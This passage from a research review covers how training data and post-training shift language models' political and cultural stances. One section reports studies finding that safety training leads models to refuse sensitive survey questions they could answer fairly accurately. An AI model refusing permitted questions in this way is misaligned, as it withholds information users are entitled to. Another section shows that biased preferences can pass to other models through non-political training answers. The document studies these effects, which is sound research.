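A model that answers neutrally in a chat also may not do so in other tasks. Trhlik and colleagues had models compare 15 countries on questions such as which has the more interesting culture. Changing the task, for example from a bare question to a video script, changed the gap between the average ranks of richer and poorer regions by an average of 1.9 places.

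The evidence that base models are neutral is therefore weak. The evidence that they lean left is stronger, but it comes from only a few models and doesn't rule out a large contribution from post-training.

### Identical post-training, different base models

Two base models given the same post-training can still end up with different values. Christian and colleagues found this in reward models, which developers usually build from existing language models. They compared two that one developer had built with the same preference data, one from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma version scored forms of "Love" highest, while the Llama version favored forms of "Freedom".

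The team then used ten reward models to score thousands of words as answers to 54 such questions. Models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than models built on Gemma did, and ranked words about relationships lower. For positive questions, the Llama models also ranked moral words about authority and fairness higher, and those about care, loyalty and sanctity lower.

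Christian and colleagues found the same split between achievement and relationships in base versions of Gemma and Llama, so it began before post-training. The difference persisted when they trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. This is good evidence that post-training can leave earlier differences in place, but it doesn't show that curation caused them, because Gemma and Llama differ in much more than their training data. The result also concerns preferences between words such as "freedom" and "love", which are very different from positions on an issue such as lending law.

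### How quickly fine-tuning changes a stance

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' stances during post-training. They fine-tuned four base models on either WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, or Alpaca, a set of synthetic tasks and answers. At intervals, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive of the topic, opposed to it or neutral.

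Training one Llama model on WildChat raised the neutral share of its answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca barely changed the neutral share but raised the supportive share by 15 points. Each shift was toward the dataset's majority stance. Among the examples related to the test topics, 72% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. People use both datasets mainly to teach models to follow instructions, so these changes in stance were side effects.

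Bhatia and colleagues then applied three kinds of preference optimization and concluded that it rarely changes the values set by fine-tuning. That conclusion seems too strong for their figures, since one method raised support on immigration by 18 points, slightly more than fine-tuning on Alpaca had, and on climate change by 27 points.

The researchers convincingly explain why other changes were small. In standard preference datasets, the better and worse responses take similar positions and differ mostly in length, tone or style. When the researchers built pairs with opposite positions, DPO had a strong effect. It greatly reinforced a stance the model already held, but moved the model only partway towards one it didn't hold.

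These results are compatible with those of Christian and colleagues. Fine-tuning may overwrite a model's stance on topics that its examples cover and leave other differences unchanged, though neither team tested this. If it does, curating pretraining data would matter most for questions that post-training rarely covers, such as how a particular religious tradition views debt.

### How post-training can amplify an imbalance

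Liu and colleagues controlled the balance of opinion directly. They used OpinionQA, which contains 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans and records how different groups answered. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had at most a high school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They kept only the questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale, which left 200 for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion.

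Half of these questions went into training, each in 25 wordings. The team varied the share of examples that gave the first group's answer from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They then trained three base models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and measured agreement with the first group as

$$\text{Agr} = \frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of questions on which the model gave each group's most common answer. Amplification is the distance by which this score overshoots the share in the data. If 70% of the examples are Democratic and the model gives the Democratic answer on 84 questions and the Republican answer on 16, agreement is 84% and amplification is 14 points.

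All the training sequences began with fine-tuning, and some added DPO, GRPO, or both. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers and learns from those that score above their average. The table shows the published amplification scores, averaged over the three models and three pairs of groups. The highest possible score is 25, and a negative score means the model's preference was less lopsided than the data.

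| Training sequence | Questions covered in training | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| Fine-tuning, DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| Fine-tuning, GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| Fine-tuning, GRPO, DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |
| Fine-tuning, DPO, GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |

On covered questions, 44 of the 45 combinations of model, groups and training sequence showed amplification. On the other questions, the models' answers still moved towards the majority in the data, but usually by less than the imbalance.

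Part of the amplification arises because Liu and colleagues recorded only each model's most probable option, so a model that learned a 70–30 split perfectly would give the majority's answer every time. When they used the full probabilities instead, amplification shrank but remained. It largely disappeared when they trained the models to reason before answering.

A modest imbalance in post-training data can therefore become a large one in what users see. If a filter cut a view's share of the relevant examples from 50% to 40%, a model that gives its most probable answer might express that view much less than 40% of the time.

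### Preferences that are hard to remove

Liu and colleagues also tried to undo a preference for one party. They fine-tuned 11 copies of each model on different mixtures of Democratic and Republican answers, then trained them further and looked for a mixture that would restore equal agreement with both parties.

A second round of fine-tuning always worked, with a mixture between 40% and 60% Democratic. Adding only DPO or only GRPO failed for at most two of the 11 copies of each model. DPO needed a clear majority of opposing answers to correct an extreme preference. The sequence ending in DPO and then GRPO failed for four Llama, five Qwen and eight OLMo copies, whatever the final mixture.

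That sequence also produced the least amplification. Both results probably occur because DPO leaves the model very confident, so it keeps writing the same answer and GRPO has little to learn from. A model trained this way responds little to its latest data and keeps whatever preference it had before, so low amplification alone doesn't show that the sequence is the fairest choice.

A preference can also spread to other models through training text that isn't political. The team took pairs of Llama models with opposite preferences and had each one answer 5,000 questions from each of three sets: sentence puzzles, exam questions and school mathematics. They then trained smaller models on those answers. On average, the smaller models leaned towards the group their teacher favoured, for all three question sets and all three pairs of groups.

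The teacher models had unusually strong preferences, so ordinary models may pass on less. But many developers train on text written by other models, and a filter that removes political documents would miss a preference carried by answers to mathematics problems. Auditors of such a dataset would need to test both the text and the model that wrote it.

### Knowledge behind a refusal

Post-training can also make a model appear not to know something. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, call this the "alignment veto". They tested 26 models on 864 survey questions from the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index, covering 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They classed 29 questions as sensitive, on subjects such as homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance.

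When a model refused to answer, they looked at the probabilities it had given to the valid options at the first token of its response. They rescaled these to add up to 1 and took the average, ŷ. They then compared it with the country's average answer, y:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{|\hat{y}-y|}{y_{\max}-y_{\min}}$$

Suppose the model's rescaled probabilities for options 1 to 4 are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Its average is 3.0. If the country's average is 3.3, the score is 0.90.

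On sensitive questions, the hidden answers behind refusals scored 0.718, while open answers scored 0.690. The hidden answers were closer to the surveys in 19 of the 23 post-trained models. Refusals became more common as post-training went on, while the accuracy of open answers changed little after DPO. The table shows this for the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3.

| Stage | Sensitive questions refused | Score of open answers |
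|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.3% | 0.599 |
| DPO | 18.6% | 0.670 |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 0.667 |

Zahraei and colleagues conclude that base models contain cultural knowledge, that this knowledge survives fine-tuning, and that preference optimization suppresses it. The rise in refusals supports the claim of suppression well. In further experiments, they could raise or lower refusals by changing the model's internal activity as it generated text, and with refusal turned off, the model gave the answer it had previously refused to give.

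The claim about knowledge is less secure. A gap of 0.028 is less than a tenth of a point on a four-point scale. The refused and answered questions also differ, and models may refuse more often when public opinion is lopsided and easy to predict. The average gap did not appear in a wider set of 222 questions that other models rated as sensitive. The team did not include base models when it searched the models' internal activity for cultural information, so that analysis can't show what was there before post-training.

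Of the 29 sensitive questions, 11 showed signs of suppression: models often refused to answer, but their hidden answers were fairly accurate. On nine others, mostly about gender equality, models answered readily but got the country's views wrong. Better pretraining data might help with those nine but would do little about the 11. A model's refusal to discuss a tradition is therefore weak evidence that a filter removed that tradition's texts. Researchers would have to test the base model too, or at least examine the probabilities behind the refusal.

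### Clustering in post-training data

Developers curate post-training data with some of the same tools they use on web pages. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta semantically deduplicated whole dialogues. Meta embedded the dialogues with RoBERTa, clustered them, and ranked those in each cluster by quality score multiplied by difficulty score. It then went down each ranking and kept a dialogue only if its similarity to the examples already seen in the cluster was below a threshold.

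As with web pages, the rule for choosing which of several similar dialogues to keep can favour some writers. Suppose two dialogues about a payday loan have nearly the same embedding. One is a short question in AAL with a quality score of 0.9 and a difficulty score of 0.4. The other is a long, multi-part request in standard English with a quality score of 0.9 and a difficulty score of 0.8. The products of these scores are 0.36 and 0.72, so the procedure keeps the second dialogue. If people who write in AAL tend to ask shorter questions, the model is trained on fewer examples of how to answer them, even if every answer was equally good.

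In the October 2026 study, Liu and colleagues used embeddings in a newer way, to filter reworded survey questions for their training set. They kept a rewording only if its embedding had a cosine similarity of at least 0.80 to the original question's. They then had a language model check that the original answer options still made sense, because a rewording can be similar in meaning and still not fit the options.

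### Why a small dataset can matter more

Political text makes up about 2.5% of documents in Olmo 3's post-training data, compared with 5.4% in the pretraining corpora that Ceron and colleagues studied, but the post-training political text is more one-sided.

| Olmo 3 dataset | Documents analysed | Left | Right | Left-leaning per right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 144,927 | 3,289 | 523 | 6.28 |
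| DPO | 223,736 | 4,205 | 941 | 4.46 |

The highest ratio in any of the pretraining corpora was 2.55. Stances were also significantly stronger in the fine-tuning data than in the pretraining corpora on five of the eight policies, and in the DPO data on three.

In such a small collection, relatively few documents can change the balance. Adding 941 right-leaning documents to the DPO data, an increase of 0.4%, would halve its ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents to 2.23. Halving the ratio in Dolma 3 this way would require adding about 2% to a corpus 5,000 times as large. A deduplication threshold or quality score that removed a few hundred right-leaning dialogues from the DPO data could raise its ratio without noticeably changing the total number of documents.

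Each document probably also has more influence on the model, because post-training comes last and its examples have the same form as the conversations in which people later ask for opinions. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, 2,500 short examples were enough to produce Llama models whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0% to 99%, depending on the mixture. Czolgowski and Iyasele used fewer than 1,200 examples to bring a Polish model, Bielik, closer to the survey answers of the groups it had represented worst. Its overall mismatch fell by 16.8%, but the worst-represented groups changed from older Americans to older Chinese people.

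The ratios don't show how far Olmo 3's post-training data shifted the model politically, because that depends largely on how each example is used in training. A request to summarise a left-wing speech may count as left-leaning without teaching the model to agree with it. In a preference pair, a left-leaning response pushes the model left only if it is the preferred response. An audit of the DPO data would therefore have to label the preferred and rejected responses separately and compare them, as Bhatia and colleagues did for two other preference datasets.
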